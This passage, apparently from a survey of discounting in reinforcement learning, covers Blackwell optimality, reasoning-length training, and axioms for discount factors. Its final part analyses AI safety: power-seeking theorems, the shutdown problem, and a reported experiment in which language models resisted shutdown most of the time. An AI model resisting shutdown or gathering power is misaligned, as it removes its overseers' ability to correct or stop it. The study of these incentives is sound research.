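A weaker result holds if the process mixes well enough, for example if every action can lead from any state to any other in one step. If γ is close enough to 1, the rule that the best discounted policy uses at a given step n maximizes the long-run risk-sensitive average when used at every step. How close γ must be can depend on n, so the theorem doesn't provide one policy that is best for every γ near 1.

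The order of the limits also matters. If γ stays fixed while time passes, the remaining gambles shrink until the decision maker acts almost as if risk didn't matter. Pitera and Stettner show that the rule for this late stage can differ from every rule that is best as γ approaches 1.

### Learning from samples

The methods above assume that the planner knows the MDP. A learner has to estimate it, and tiny errors can change which policy is Blackwell optimal.

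Suppose a door connects the two rooms and going through it in either direction gives a reward of −100. If both rooms give a reward of exactly 1 per step, the only Blackwell-optimal policy is to stay put. If room 1 gives 1.01 instead, the optimal policy is to go to room 1, though this beats staying put only when γ exceeds 0.9999. If room 1 gives 0.99, the optimal policy is to go to room 2. The Blackwell discount factor approaches 1 as the difference in rewards shrinks to zero, but drops to 0 when the rewards are exactly equal. No finite amount of noisy data can show that two rewards are exactly equal.

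Boone and Tuynman (2025), in *Towards Blackwell Optimality*, show that a learner can still find a correct policy in the long run. Their algorithm, HOPE, tries actions at random and estimates the MDP from the results. It then runs a version of policy iteration that treats nearly equal scores as ties and breaks them at the next level. After t steps, the tolerance for a tie is t^(−1/4), which is 0.1 after 10,000 steps and 0.01 after 100 million. Estimation errors shrink faster, at roughly t^(−1/2), so HOPE continues to recognize real ties even as the tolerance becomes small enough to detect any real difference. The probability that HOPE recommends a wrong policy therefore falls to zero, provided every state is reachable from every other.

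But an algorithm that has learned an optimal policy may never be able to confirm that it is optimal. Boone and Tuynman show that an algorithm can stop after finitely many steps and guarantee its policy's optimality, with any chosen level of confidence, only if exactly one policy is Bellman optimal. A policy is Bellman optimal if Howard's method would find no improvement to it. The rooms don't meet this condition when their pay is equal. Staying put is Bellman optimal, but so is moving from room 2 to room 1 and staying there, even though the move wastes 100.

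The same condition applies whether the goal is the best gain, the best bias or a Blackwell-optimal policy, so aiming only for the best average reward doesn't make certification possible in any more MDPs. When the condition holds, HOPE can stop once every MDP within its margin of error has the same Bellman-optimal policy.

The impossibility result concerns exact optimality. A learner that only has to get within 0.001 of the best gain could safely recommend staying put once the data showed that the rooms' rewards differed by less than 0.001. Boone and Tuynman suggest near-optimal policies as a way around their result.

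### Shorter reasoning in language models

Ayoub and colleagues used Blackwell optimality to train language models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens. If a model earns the reward of 1 for a correct answer with probability p, and L is the average length of a successful answer in steps, the discounted score for γ near 1 is approximately

p × (1 − (1−γ)(L−1)).

Ayoub and colleagues prove that a Blackwell-optimal policy, which remains optimal as γ approaches 1, has the highest accuracy available and, among equally accurate policies, the shortest successful answers on average. Their proof covers a restricted set of policies, which is more realistic for a neural network.

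With a lower γ, brevity can outweigh accuracy. Suppose one policy is right 90% of the time in 500 tokens, another is right 90% of the time in 300, and a third is right 80% of the time in 100. At γ = 0.9999, the second scores highest, with 0.87. At γ = 0.999, the third scores highest, with 0.72 against 0.67 for the second. These two score equally at about γ = 0.9994. For answers 100 times as long, 1−γ would have to be about 100 times smaller to give the same scores.

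In the experiments, Ayoub and colleagues discounted the reward for correctness only by the number of reasoning tokens, and did not discount a separate reward for correct formatting. When they discounted by the length of the whole response, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of primary-school maths problems, fell by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, and the models sometimes left out tags that the verifier needed or dropped zeros from long numbers. They also penalised the model for moving too far from a recent version of itself, which kept it from learning to stop reasoning altogether.

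They chose γ by experiment, taking for each model and dataset the value that gave the shortest answers without lowering training accuracy below that of undiscounted training. The table shows the results on test problems.

| Model | Test | Accuracy without discounting | Accuracy with discounting | Tokens without | Tokens with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 91.1% | 91.1% | 218 | 170 |
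| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% | 81.1% | 125 | 109 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 64.8% | 64.6% | 491 | 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% | 24.8% | 328 | 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% | 61.0% | 1,134 | 716 |
| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% | 19.3% | 1,264 | 800 |
| Phi-4 | MINERVA | 28.5% | 29.9% | 554 | 318 |
| Phi-4 | OLYMPIAD | 36.9% | 35.7% | 1,060 | 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% | 59.5% | 737 | 582 |
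| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% | 10.7% | 891 | 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | MINERVA | 27.2% | 27.4% | 522 | 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | OLYMPIAD | 35.1% | 34.8% | 798 | 684 |

Answers became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy mostly stayed about the same. The large gains on AMC 2023 are harder to interpret because the theory predicts equal accuracy and the training data for those two models included problems from earlier AMC contests. The selection rule excluded any γ that hurt training accuracy, so the table cannot show how easily a badly chosen γ reduces accuracy. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3 1.7B, lowering γ kept shortening the answers but could make them less accurate.

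## Do rational preferences require one fixed discount factor?

Koopmans derived a single discount factor for someone ranking consumption programs that are certain to arrive as planned. In reinforcement learning, rewards depend on chance and on what the agent does later. Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that axioms about rational choice still lead to discounting in this setting, but the factor γ can vary with the state and the action and can sometimes exceed 1.

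### Seven axioms

The axioms concern prospects, each of which is a starting state together with a policy to follow from there. The policy may depend on the whole history. Pitis avoided ranking trajectories, the single sequences of states and actions that actually occur, because it is unclear how to judge a trajectory in which the agent took a serious risk and no harm resulted. The ranking of prospects must not depend on the date or on earlier events, although a designer can include any relevant history in the state.

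In the table, p, q and r are prospects or lotteries over prospects, and Π and Ω are policies.

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Asymmetry | If p is better than q, then q is not better than p |
| Negative transitivity | If p is not better than q, and q is not better than r, then p is not better than r |
| Independence | If p is better than q, then a 30% chance of p is better than a 30% chance of q when the other 70% leads to the same thing, and likewise for other probabilities |
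| Continuity | If p is better than q and q is better than r, then some gamble between p and r is better than q, and some other gamble between them is worse |
| Irrelevance of unrealizable actions | Two policies are equally good from a state if they differ only in situations that cannot arise from there |
| Dynamic consistency | Taking action a and then following Π is better than taking a and then following Ω exactly when, after a, following Π is better than following Ω |
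| Horizon continuity | Following Π for n steps and Ω afterwards approaches the utility of following Π forever as n grows |

The first four axioms are von Neumann and Morgenstern's. They guarantee a utility U such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Some of these comparisons are hypothetical, since an agent never chooses which state to start in. Pitis suggests imagining a designer who makes such choices behind a "veil of ignorance".

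### Dynamic consistency and stationarity

Pitis compares dynamic consistency to Koopmans's stationarity, under which removing a common first period leaves a ranking unchanged. Dynamic consistency likewise preserves the ranking of two policies when a common first action is removed, but the agent then compares them from the states where that action leads. Because the ranking doesn't depend on the date, the agent will still agree with its plan after taking the action. This rules out the person who plans to wait for 120 and then takes the 100.

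The axiom applies after the agent acts but before it learns the next state. Π can therefore be better than Ω on average and still be worse in some possible next states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) instead applies consistency after the next state is known. If one continuation is at least as good as another in every possible next state, it must also be at least as good before that state is known. This condition alone doesn't determine how to weigh a gain in one state against a loss in another, which expected utility does by averaging.

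### A reward plus a variable factor

Pitis's central result follows in three steps:

1. Pick a state s and an action a. We can score any later policy Π by its utility before the action, U(s, aΠ), or by its expected utility after the action, E[U(s′, Π)], where s′ is the next state.
2. By dynamic consistency, both scores rank all policies the same way, including random mixtures of policies.
3. Both are expected-utility scores, and two such scores with the same ranking can differ only in their zero point and unit. One is therefore a constant plus a positive multiple of the other.

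If we call the constant R(s,a) and the multiple Γ(s,a), then

U(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + Γ(s,a) × E[U(s′, Π)].

This looks like the Bellman equation with Γ(s,a) in place of γ. If the values of two continuations differ by 10 after an action with Γ = 0.9, they differ by 9 before it. The proof handles each state and action separately, so Γ can vary between them.

Koopmans's recursion also allows the discount factor to vary until he adds the stronger independence condition. Epstein and Hynes's version fits the formula above, with a discount factor of e^(−u) that depends on current consumption.

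A constant discount factor requires a further axiom. Bastianello and Faro derive a single factor for uncertain income streams from strong stationarity, which requires that inserting the same random income into two streams, at any date, never changes their ranking. A cautious manager choosing between solar and carbon could reasonably violate this axiom.

### The cliff example

Pitis illustrates the problem with an agent that walks along a cliff forever. The cliff has three parallel paths, and the agent can jump down one path at a time but cannot climb back up. The table gives some of the utilities Pitis assigns and the values in a model with γ = 0.9.

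| Starting path and behaviour | Utility | Value with γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low, stay forever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle, jump at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle, walk one step, then jump | 70 | 70 |
| Middle, stay forever | 0 | −20 |
| High, jump at once, then jump again | 70 | 70 |
| High, walk one step, then jump twice | 60 | 60 |
| High, stay forever | 50 | −30 |

The model's reward for a step on each path follows from comparing walking one step before jumping with jumping at once. The reward must be 70 − 0.9 × 80 = −2 on the middle path and 60 − 0.9 × 70 = −3 on the high path. Repeating these rewards forever gives discounted totals of −20 and −30, so the middle path ranks above the high path in the model, although the high path is better by 50.

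No other fixed γ helps. The two rewards, 70 − 80γ and 60 − 70γ, differ by 10(1−γ). Over an endless walk, the discounted differences add up to 10(1−γ)/(1−γ) = 10, so the middle path's value in the model is always 10 higher than the high path's.

A variable factor fits all the utilities. On the high path, a step followed by two jumps is worth 60, so 60 = R + 70Γ. Staying forever is worth 50 both before and after a step, so 50 = R + 50Γ. Solving the two equations gives Γ = 0.5 and R = 25. The same method gives Γ = 0.875 and R = 0 on the middle path.

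Pitis doesn't explain these utilities, and they may seem odd, but they satisfy all seven axioms. The example depends on having only three states. We can reproduce the utilities with γ = 0.9 by adding a final state worth zero, with a 44% chance of ending there after each step on the high path and a 3% chance after each step on the middle path, but the model would then include a danger that the cliff doesn't have.

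### Can the factor exceed 1?

Suppose that an agent trying to stay on the high path slides to the middle path half the time, and that Γ for this action is 1.2. If the agent keeps trying to stay up, and jumps to the low path after it slides, its utility satisfies

U = 25 + 1.2 × (½U + ½ × 80),

which gives U = 182.5. After n successful steps, later payoffs have a weight of 1.2ⁿ, but the chance of getting that far is only 0.5ⁿ. The expected weight is 0.6ⁿ, so horizon continuity holds. The axioms allow a factor above 1 for some actions as long as discounting wins in the long run.

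Meyer in 1976 and Epstein in 1983 derived the same formula but concluded that Γ could not exceed 1, because they assumed that every conceivable trajectory has a utility and that these utilities are bounded. Suppose we add a step with a factor of 1.2 to the start of two trajectories whose utilities differ by 1. The difference becomes 1.2, then 1.44 if we add the step again, and about 9,100 after 50 such steps, so it eventually exceeds any bound.

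Pitis rejects the assumption that an agent must rank every conceivable trajectory. For example, a chess player has no reason to evaluate a game of the opening move e4 repeated forever, because the rules don't allow it. If an agent cannot repeat an action with a discount factor above 1, the utilities of all possible trajectories can still converge.

This reply is less convincing for the agent on the slippery path, which can stay up for any finite number of steps. After 20 successes, which have a probability of about one in a million, later payoffs have 38 times their original weight. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how much any outcome can matter could reasonably reject this part of the model.

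Economists have studied a similar condition for models in which outside events change the discount factor. *Dynamic Programming with State-Dependent Discounting* (2019) shows that the usual methods work under "eventual discounting", which requires the expected product of the factors to fall below 1 over some number of periods. If the factor alternates between 1.05 and 0.9, for example, the product over two periods is 0.945. The condition is more likely to fail when high factors tend to persist. The paper leaves open the case where the factor depends on the decision maker's own actions.

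A factor above 1 can also break learning methods that choose actions at random. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, gives an example with one state and two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 10 and has a factor of 0.5, so taking it forever is worth 20. The risky action gives a reward of −25 and has a factor of 2. Taking it once before playing safe is worth −25 + 2 × 20 = 15, taking it twice is worth 5, and taking it three times is worth −15.

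The best policy avoids the risky action, but many systems give every action some probability and add a bonus for varied choices. If the choices are random enough, the Bellman equation for such a system has no finite solution. Horizon continuity rules out this example, because the utility of taking the risky action n times before playing safe falls without limit as n grows. Pitis proves that if the long run is discounted under every stationary policy, the equation has exactly one solution however random the choices are.

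### A fixed γ for the optimal policy

A model with a fixed γ can always reproduce the best behaviour. Let U\* be the utility of acting optimally. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis defines the reward

R(s,a) = U\*(s,a) − γE[U\*(s′)].

Adding γE[U\*(s′)] back gives U\*(s,a), so U\* solves the Bellman equation and the same policy is optimal. Therefore, for any optimal agent that satisfies the axioms, some reward function with a fixed γ can explain its behaviour.

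The theorem holds even at γ = 0. In that case, jumping from the high path has a reward of 70 and walking on has a reward of 60, so an agent that looks only at the next reward makes the right choice. The γ in this theorem therefore doesn't measure how the agent values the future. The designer also has to know U\* before writing down the rewards, which means solving the problem first.

The guarantee covers only optimal behaviour. Suppose an agent on the high path has not learned that it can jump from the middle path to the low one. It can stay there forever, which is worth 50, or jump to the middle path and remain on it, which is worth −2 with the factors Pitis uses. In the fixed-γ model, the same options are worth −30 and −20, so the agent jumps and loses 52.

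Pitis also derives a formula for the gap between a policy's true utility and its value in the model. The gap vanishes as the policy approaches the optimal one, but the model can still rank two suboptimal policies in the wrong order. This matters because a general-purpose agent may never find the optimal policy.

### Discounting by transition

White (2016), in *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, had already proposed, for practical reasons, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that varies with the current state, the action and the next state. A factor of 0 marks the end of an episode, so one set of methods can handle both episodic and continuing tasks. Pitis presents the axioms as a justification for a slightly more general version.

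In one of White's examples, a simulated taxi loses 1 point for most steps and a little more for turning, especially with a passenger aboard. The discount factor is 0.99 except at the pick-up. If the factor there is 0, the taxi ignores everything after the pick-up. It reaches the passenger with few turns but has to make more turns later, for a total of −8. If the factor is 0.1, the taxi takes some account of the onward journey and scores −7.7.

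It also matters where the designer sets the discount factor to zero. When White applied the zero to being at the pick-up point with a passenger aboard, instead of to the act of picking the passenger up, the taxi kept driving back to that point because each return cut off the future costs. The passenger never reached the destination.

### An axiom for rewards that depend only on the latest step

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines Richard Sutton's claim that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. It starts with preferences over finite histories of observations and actions. The four expected-utility axioms already give each history a utility, so we can define a step's reward as the change in utility it causes. But that reward may depend on the entire preceding history.

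To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they added an axiom called Temporal γ-Indifference. Let tA be the history that starts with step t and continues with A. Each step must have a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 that makes the agent indifferent between two gambles:

- tA with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and B otherwise
- tB with probability 1/(1+γ(t)), and A otherwise

The utilities satisfy U(tA) − U(tB) = γ(t) × [U(A) − U(B)], where tA means step t followed by A. For example, suppose A is worth 12, B is worth 0, and step t gives a reward of 5 with a discount factor of ½. Then tA is worth 11 and tB is worth 5. A gamble with a ⅔ chance of tA and a ⅓ chance of B is worth 7⅓, and so is a gamble with a ⅔ chance of tB and a ⅓ chance of A.

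Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when U(tA) = r(t) + γ(t)U(A) for some reward r. A constant γ below 1 gives ordinary discounting, a constant γ of 1 gives an undiscounted total, and a γ that is occasionally 0 gives separate episodes.

The fifth axiom is so close to this formula that it gives it little independent support. But if we remove the limit of 1 and leave aside steps with γ(t) = 0, the fifth axiom is equivalent, given the other four, to a simpler condition: A is at least as good as B exactly when tA is at least as good as tB. This is Koopmans's stationarity applied to gambles over histories. So stationarity and expected utility together still allow a different factor for every step.

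Some ordinary preferences violate the condition. A diner who likes variety may prefer meat on Tuesday after eating fish on Monday, but fish after eating meat. A reward based only on the current dish cannot express this preference. Bowling and colleagues discuss an abstract version of the problem, which a designer can solve by including the earlier choice in the state.

Their theorem also needs a rule for using the ranking of finite histories to rank policies that run forever. Bowling and colleagues use the overtaking criterion, which leaves some pairs of policies unranked even when the ranking of histories is complete. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this rule natural but "just one choice".

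Recent extensions keep the approach but change the axioms. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses a single γ but drops the continuity axiom. The reward then becomes a list of numbers in order of priority, so a designer could put safety first and use speed only to break ties. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) accepts the theorem but argues that open-ended evolution is a kind of goal-directed behaviour that the reward hypothesis doesn't describe.

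### Combining goals with different discount factors

Even if each goal has its own fixed γ, the combined objective may not have one. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which an agent chooses between work and play at every step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with γ = 0.5, work gives 0.3 with γ = 0.9, and the agent adds the two discounted totals.

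| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The agent plays today and plans to work from tomorrow. Tomorrow it faces the same choice and makes the same plan, so it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis shows that this problem is general. Suppose the combined preference satisfies the expected-utility axioms and is indifferent between two options whenever every individual goal is. Its utility must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant, by a theorem of the economist John Harsanyi. If the combined preference is also dynamically consistent, its discount factor must equal that of every goal with a nonzero weight, which is impossible when those factors differ.

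To keep to its original plan, the agent would have to multiply the weight of work relative to play by 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 at each step. After one step, work would count for 0.54 and play for 0.5, so the agent would start working. But the reward would then depend on elapsed time as well as the current action. Pitis proposes enlarging the state to track such information, with one extra parameter for each goal.

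### What one γ assumes

An axiom can require a fixed discount factor directly. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts Temporal γ-Indifference by requiring one factor to work in every case, and calls the result Fixed Discount Indifference. This axiom makes the assumption explicit but gives no further reason to accept it.

A designer can test whether one discount factor fits by choosing two futures and asking how much a given step reduces the difference between them. Bowling and colleagues provide an algorithm that recovers the reward and discount factor for each step from such comparisons. A single γ is correct only if every step has the same factor. For instance, taking a permanent job would have to reduce the difference between any two later outcomes by the same proportion as spending another day looking for one.

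In a game with a known scoring rule, the designer can compare policies by their scores and adjust γ to improve those scores. When a system serves several people with different goals, choosing a single γ also assumes something about what those people want, and they can reject that assumption while still satisfying expected utility and dynamic consistency.

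## Do short horizons remove the incentive to gain power or avoid shutdown?

In AI safety, a low γ can be chosen to make an agent safer rather than to represent anyone's time preferences. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any long-term goal, and an agent can usually pursue its goal only while it is running. An agent that cares only about the next few steps seems to have less reason to acquire them or resist being switched off.

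Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at each step, starting with the next, until an operator switches it off, and 0 after that. The operator is about to switch it off, but the agent can prevent this by giving up some reward now. The future rewards it would keep are worth γ + γ² + γ³ + … = γ/(1−γ) now, so the agent would give up at most that much.

Gathering resources is similar. Suppose the agent can give up its income of 1 per step for k steps and earn 2 per step from then on. This is worthwhile when 2γᵏ > 1, that is, when k is shorter than the half-life.

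| γ | Most the agent would pay to stay on | Longest wait it would accept to double its income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | None |
| 0.9 | 9 | 6 steps |
| 0.99 | 99 | 68 steps |
| 0.999 | 999 | 692 steps |

### When a low γ is not enough

Only γ = 0 completely removes the incentive to stay on. At γ = 0.1, an agent that receives a reward of 1 per step still resists shutdown if resisting reduces its reward by less than 0.11. If it received 1,000 per step, it would give up as much as 111 to stay on, more than an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up to keep receiving 1 per step.

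A low γ discourages early preparation against shutdown more than last-minute resistance. If the shutdown is 50 steps away, an agent with γ = 0.9 would give up only 0.05 units of reward today to prevent it, while an agent with γ = 0.99 would give up 60. But if the first agent can still reach the off switch at step 50, it will give up as much as 9 units then. Exponential discounting with a constant γ is time-consistent, so the agent plans this later resistance from the start.

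A series of short investments can also lead an agent to forgo income for much longer than its effective horizon. Suppose an agent has ten chances, one after another, to double its income, and each takes five steps without income. At γ = 0.9, each doubling multiplies the value of the plan by 2 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 1.18, so the best plan is to take all ten. The agent then goes 50 steps without income, five times its effective horizon, to earn 1,024 times its original income per step.

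An agent that maximizes average reward would accept any one-time loss of reward to stay on, because its long-run average is 1 if it keeps running and 0 if it doesn't. A Blackwell-optimal agent would do the same, because Blackwell optimality depends on what happens as γ approaches 1. A discounting agent would accept a loss of a million only if γ were above about 0.999999.

The average-reward and Blackwell criteria differ if the work is going to end anyway. Suppose only 100 payments of 1 remain. The long-run average is zero whether or not the agent resists shutdown, so an average-reward agent is indifferent, even if resisting costs a million. A Blackwell-optimal agent resists if the cost is below 100. A job that ends can therefore limit the incentive to resist even for an extremely patient agent.

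### What Turner and colleagues proved

These examples assume a particular reward function. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions in an MDP with finitely many states. They considered every way of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, whatever the original rewards, at least as many reassignments make it optimal as make the other optimal.

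For example, suppose an agent can switch off permanently or enter a hub. At the hub, it can stay or move permanently to room A or room B. There are 24 ways to assign rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 per step to the off state, the hub and the two rooms.

| γ | Assignments that favour staying on | Assignments that favour switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.4 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.6 | 16 | 8 |
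| 0.9 | 18 | 6 |
| Average reward | 18 | 6 |

At γ close to 0, only the hub's reward and the off state's reward matter, and each is equally likely to be higher. A higher γ gives more weight to the rooms' rewards, which the agent can reach only by staying on. The size of the rewards also matters, since 18 assignments favour staying on even at γ = 0.1 if the highest reward is 40 instead of 4.

One of Turner and colleagues' results holds for every γ, provided that the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow the other. In the example, staying in the hub forever is a copy of staying off forever, with the hub in place of the off state. The agent has two further options if it stays on, so staying on tends to be optimal at every γ.

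This symmetry is hard to satisfy. If the agent could not stop in the hub, no option on that side would match being off from the next step onward, and the result would not apply.

Their results for average reward apply more widely because they depend only on where the agent can end up. With the corridor, it can end up in either room or the off state, and 16 of the 24 assignments favour staying on. In the video game Pac-Man, dying leads to a single game-over state, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other outcomes. Average-reward agents therefore tend to avoid dying, even though most of the reward functions don't resemble the game's real score.

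Turner and colleagues prove less about γ just below 1. They define a state's power as the agent's average ability to earn reward from the next step on, across a range of reward functions. An action that leads to strictly more power at γ = 1 also does so when γ is close enough to 1. They leave open whether an action that is more likely to be optimal at γ = 1 is also more likely to be optimal when γ is close to 1. They only conjecture that agents with γ near 1 tend to gather resources at the expense of others.

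A tendency that holds at every γ can be very weak at low γ. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the off state has a power of ½, and a state from which the agent can choose one of two states to stay in permanently has a power of ⅔. Both figures are the same at every γ because the definition of power divides total future reward by γ/(1−γ). Without that division, the difference in power between the two states would be 16.5 at γ = 0.99, 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and 0.02 at γ = 0.1.

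An action that leads to more power also isn't always more likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action leading to more power is optimal only a third of the time. They caution that their theorems concern optimal policies, which trained systems rarely follow.

### Do counts of reward functions predict behaviour?

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that these theorems don't show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. An agent with more power in this sense is better placed to achieve its goals, which might include helping people. The claim that an agent would avoid shutdown is also much weaker than the claim that it would seek control over everyone.

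In another objection, Thorstad imagines designers replacing the single off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. In the average-reward version of the hub example, a four-state Dreamland would contain the highest of seven different rewards in four-sevenths of the assignments. If agents behaved this way, designers could make them safe by adding pointless states. But if agents would stay out because they saw that all these states amount to being switched off, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents do.

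Thorstad also objects that we learn little about a particular agent by reassigning its rewards. Suppose a decent person could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning the person's values among these four outcomes would favour one of the crimes, but that doesn't make the person likely to commit one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

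These objections weaken the case that a typical agent will resist shutdown. They don't affect the calculation for an agent known to receive a reward of 1 per step while running and nothing when off. For that agent, the incentive to resist still grows with γ.

### Thornley's theorems

*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) starts from an agent's preferences instead of a distribution of rewards. The problem is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is difficult.

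The First Theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent the press or try to cause it. The agent will try to prevent the press if it prefers what happens when nobody presses the button, and try to cause it if it prefers what happens after a press. The theorem assumes that the agent thinks at least one step ahead, prefers a higher chance of a better result, and doesn't mind interfering with the button as such. It also assumes that the agent's preferences meet three consistency conditions.

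Under the Second Theorem, an agent that cares about how well it does will usually have a preference about the button. Suppose an agent discovers between zero and five facts in either a short run or a long run, and prefers more facts to fewer in runs of the same length. This gives 36 possible pairs of a short run and a long run. If the agent's preferences are transitive and also complete, meaning that it either prefers one of any two options or is exactly indifferent between them, it can be indifferent in at most six of these pairs. In the other 30 or more, it prefers one of the two lengths, which gives it a reason to influence the button.

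Influencing the button usually takes time and resources, so an agent's willingness to do it can depend on its patience, which the Third Theorem takes into account. Suppose an agent finds five facts per step, and someone will press the button at step 3 unless the agent gives up some of its work at step 1 to prevent this. Preventing the press lets the agent run for one more step and find another five facts. If the agent discounts exponentially and counts shutdown as zero, it will give up to 5γ² facts to do so. This is about 4 facts at γ = 0.9, 1.25 at γ = 0.5 and 0.05 at γ = 0.1.

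The theorem itself doesn't assume exponential discounting. It requires only minimal patience, meaning that there is some stream of payoffs for which the agent would accept a loss now for a big enough gain later, and would refuse some gain now because of the loss it causes later. The proof compares that stream with one that starts the same way but ends in shutdown before the later payoff:

1. Suppose the agent prefers the full stream to shutdown. It likes the version with a loss now and a gain later even better, so by transitivity it prefers that version to shutdown as well. It will therefore accept a loss now as part of a plan that avoids shutdown.
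2. Suppose it prefers shutdown to the full stream. It likes the version with a gain now and a loss later even less, so it will give up that gain to be shut down.
3. If it is indifferent between the full stream and shutdown, both conclusions follow.

In the first case, the plan that avoids shutdown also includes the later gain, so the proof doesn't show that the agent would accept the loss only to avoid shutdown. The discounting agent in the example would, however. Thornley concludes that the more patient an agent is, the more it will sacrifice to influence whether the shutdown button is pressed.

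Designers could train an agent to dislike interfering with the button, but Thornley doubts they could be confident that the dislike was strong and general enough. A more patient agent would need a stronger dislike. For the agent that earns 1 per step, a penalty of 20 for interfering would be enough at γ = 0.9, where staying on is worth 9, but not at γ = 0.99, where staying on is worth 99.

### Would an agent still resist if asked to stop?

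In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) replies to the First Theorem but not to the theorem about patience. He compares the agent to a dog that prefers to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The First Theorem describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to shut down. A request gives the agent new information, because people may have noticed that its work is about to cause a disaster. An agent that cares about what people want may also be unwilling to ignore the request.

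If this is right, patience could make an agent more willing to shut down, because patience strengthens a preference for shutdown as well as one against it. Suppose the agent concludes from the request that it would lose 0.5 units of reward per step by continuing, because its reward counts the harm to people. It would then give up as much as 4.5 units of reward to be switched off at γ = 0.9, and as much as 49.5 at γ = 0.99.

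The reply works only if the agent cares about the harm and believes the warning. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to show that agents would lack this concern, which is a much stronger claim than saying they won't always do what people want. But an agent without this concern would still have the incentive Thornley describes.

Thorstad also criticizes a 2023 theorem by Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár about situations an agent never met in training. If a reward function favours shutdown in such a situation, swapping the off state's reward with that of a state the agent can keep returning to produces a reward function that favours staying on, provided γ is high enough. Krakovna and Kramár assume that training is equally likely to produce either reward function. Thorstad considers this implausible because modern systems can apply what they have learned to new situations.

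Experiments suggest that even a short task can lead language models to resist shutdown. In a study that Thorstad discusses, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and announced partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted 88–95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply with the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3, 0% for GPT-5 and 72% for Grok 4.

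Finishing the list would have been reason enough to resist, so the models didn't need a long-term goal. But they may also have misunderstood what they were supposed to do. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained exactly how to comply.

### Limiting how far an agent plans

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) proposes agents that plan in a deliberately inaccurate model of the world. The agent finds the best action in that model and performs it in the real world. In one design, the model has a short time horizon, so the agent ignores anything after that horizon. Holtman also designs an emergency stop button and a safety interlock that stops the agent before its intelligence grows explosively.

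A fixed cut-off can exclude distant payoffs that discounting would still count. An agent with a 10-step horizon ignores a payoff at step 50, however large. But it may still resist an immediate shutdown. If it receives a reward of 1 per step and counts the current step and the next nine, avoiding shutdown after the current step is worth 9, the same as at γ = 0.9.

An agent that keeps moving its horizon forward can also gather far more resources than it planned to. Suppose it counts only its income over the next 11 steps, starts at 1 per step, and has the same ten chances to double its income. If it skips the first chance, it earns 11. If it invests, it earns nothing for five steps and then 2 per step for six, a total of 12, so it invests. After those five steps, it faces the same choice at twice the scale, with 24 from investing and 22 from skipping, so it invests again. After all ten investments,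 it earns 1,024 per step.

Another option is to reward the agent for shutting down. *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) notes that an objective that reflects human values badly can still encourage shutdown if its γ is low. For example, suppose an agent would otherwise receive 1 per step, starting at the next step. It will accept a reward of 5 for switching off if γ is below 5/6, but at γ = 0.99 it would need more than 99. If the reward is too large, the agent has an incentive to get itself switched off before doing its work, which is the other half of Thornley's problem.

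Gunter and colleagues studied whether an agent that shuts down in one environment would also do so in a slightly different one. Suppose every nearly optimal policy shuts down within N steps on average. They prove that in a sufficiently similar environment, policies that are even closer to optimal shut down within N + 1 steps on average, as long as no other state closely resembles being off. Without this condition, a tiny change can introduce a state in which the agent only appears to be off and later resumes its activity. Even when the theorem applies, the agent might resist for a while before shutting down.

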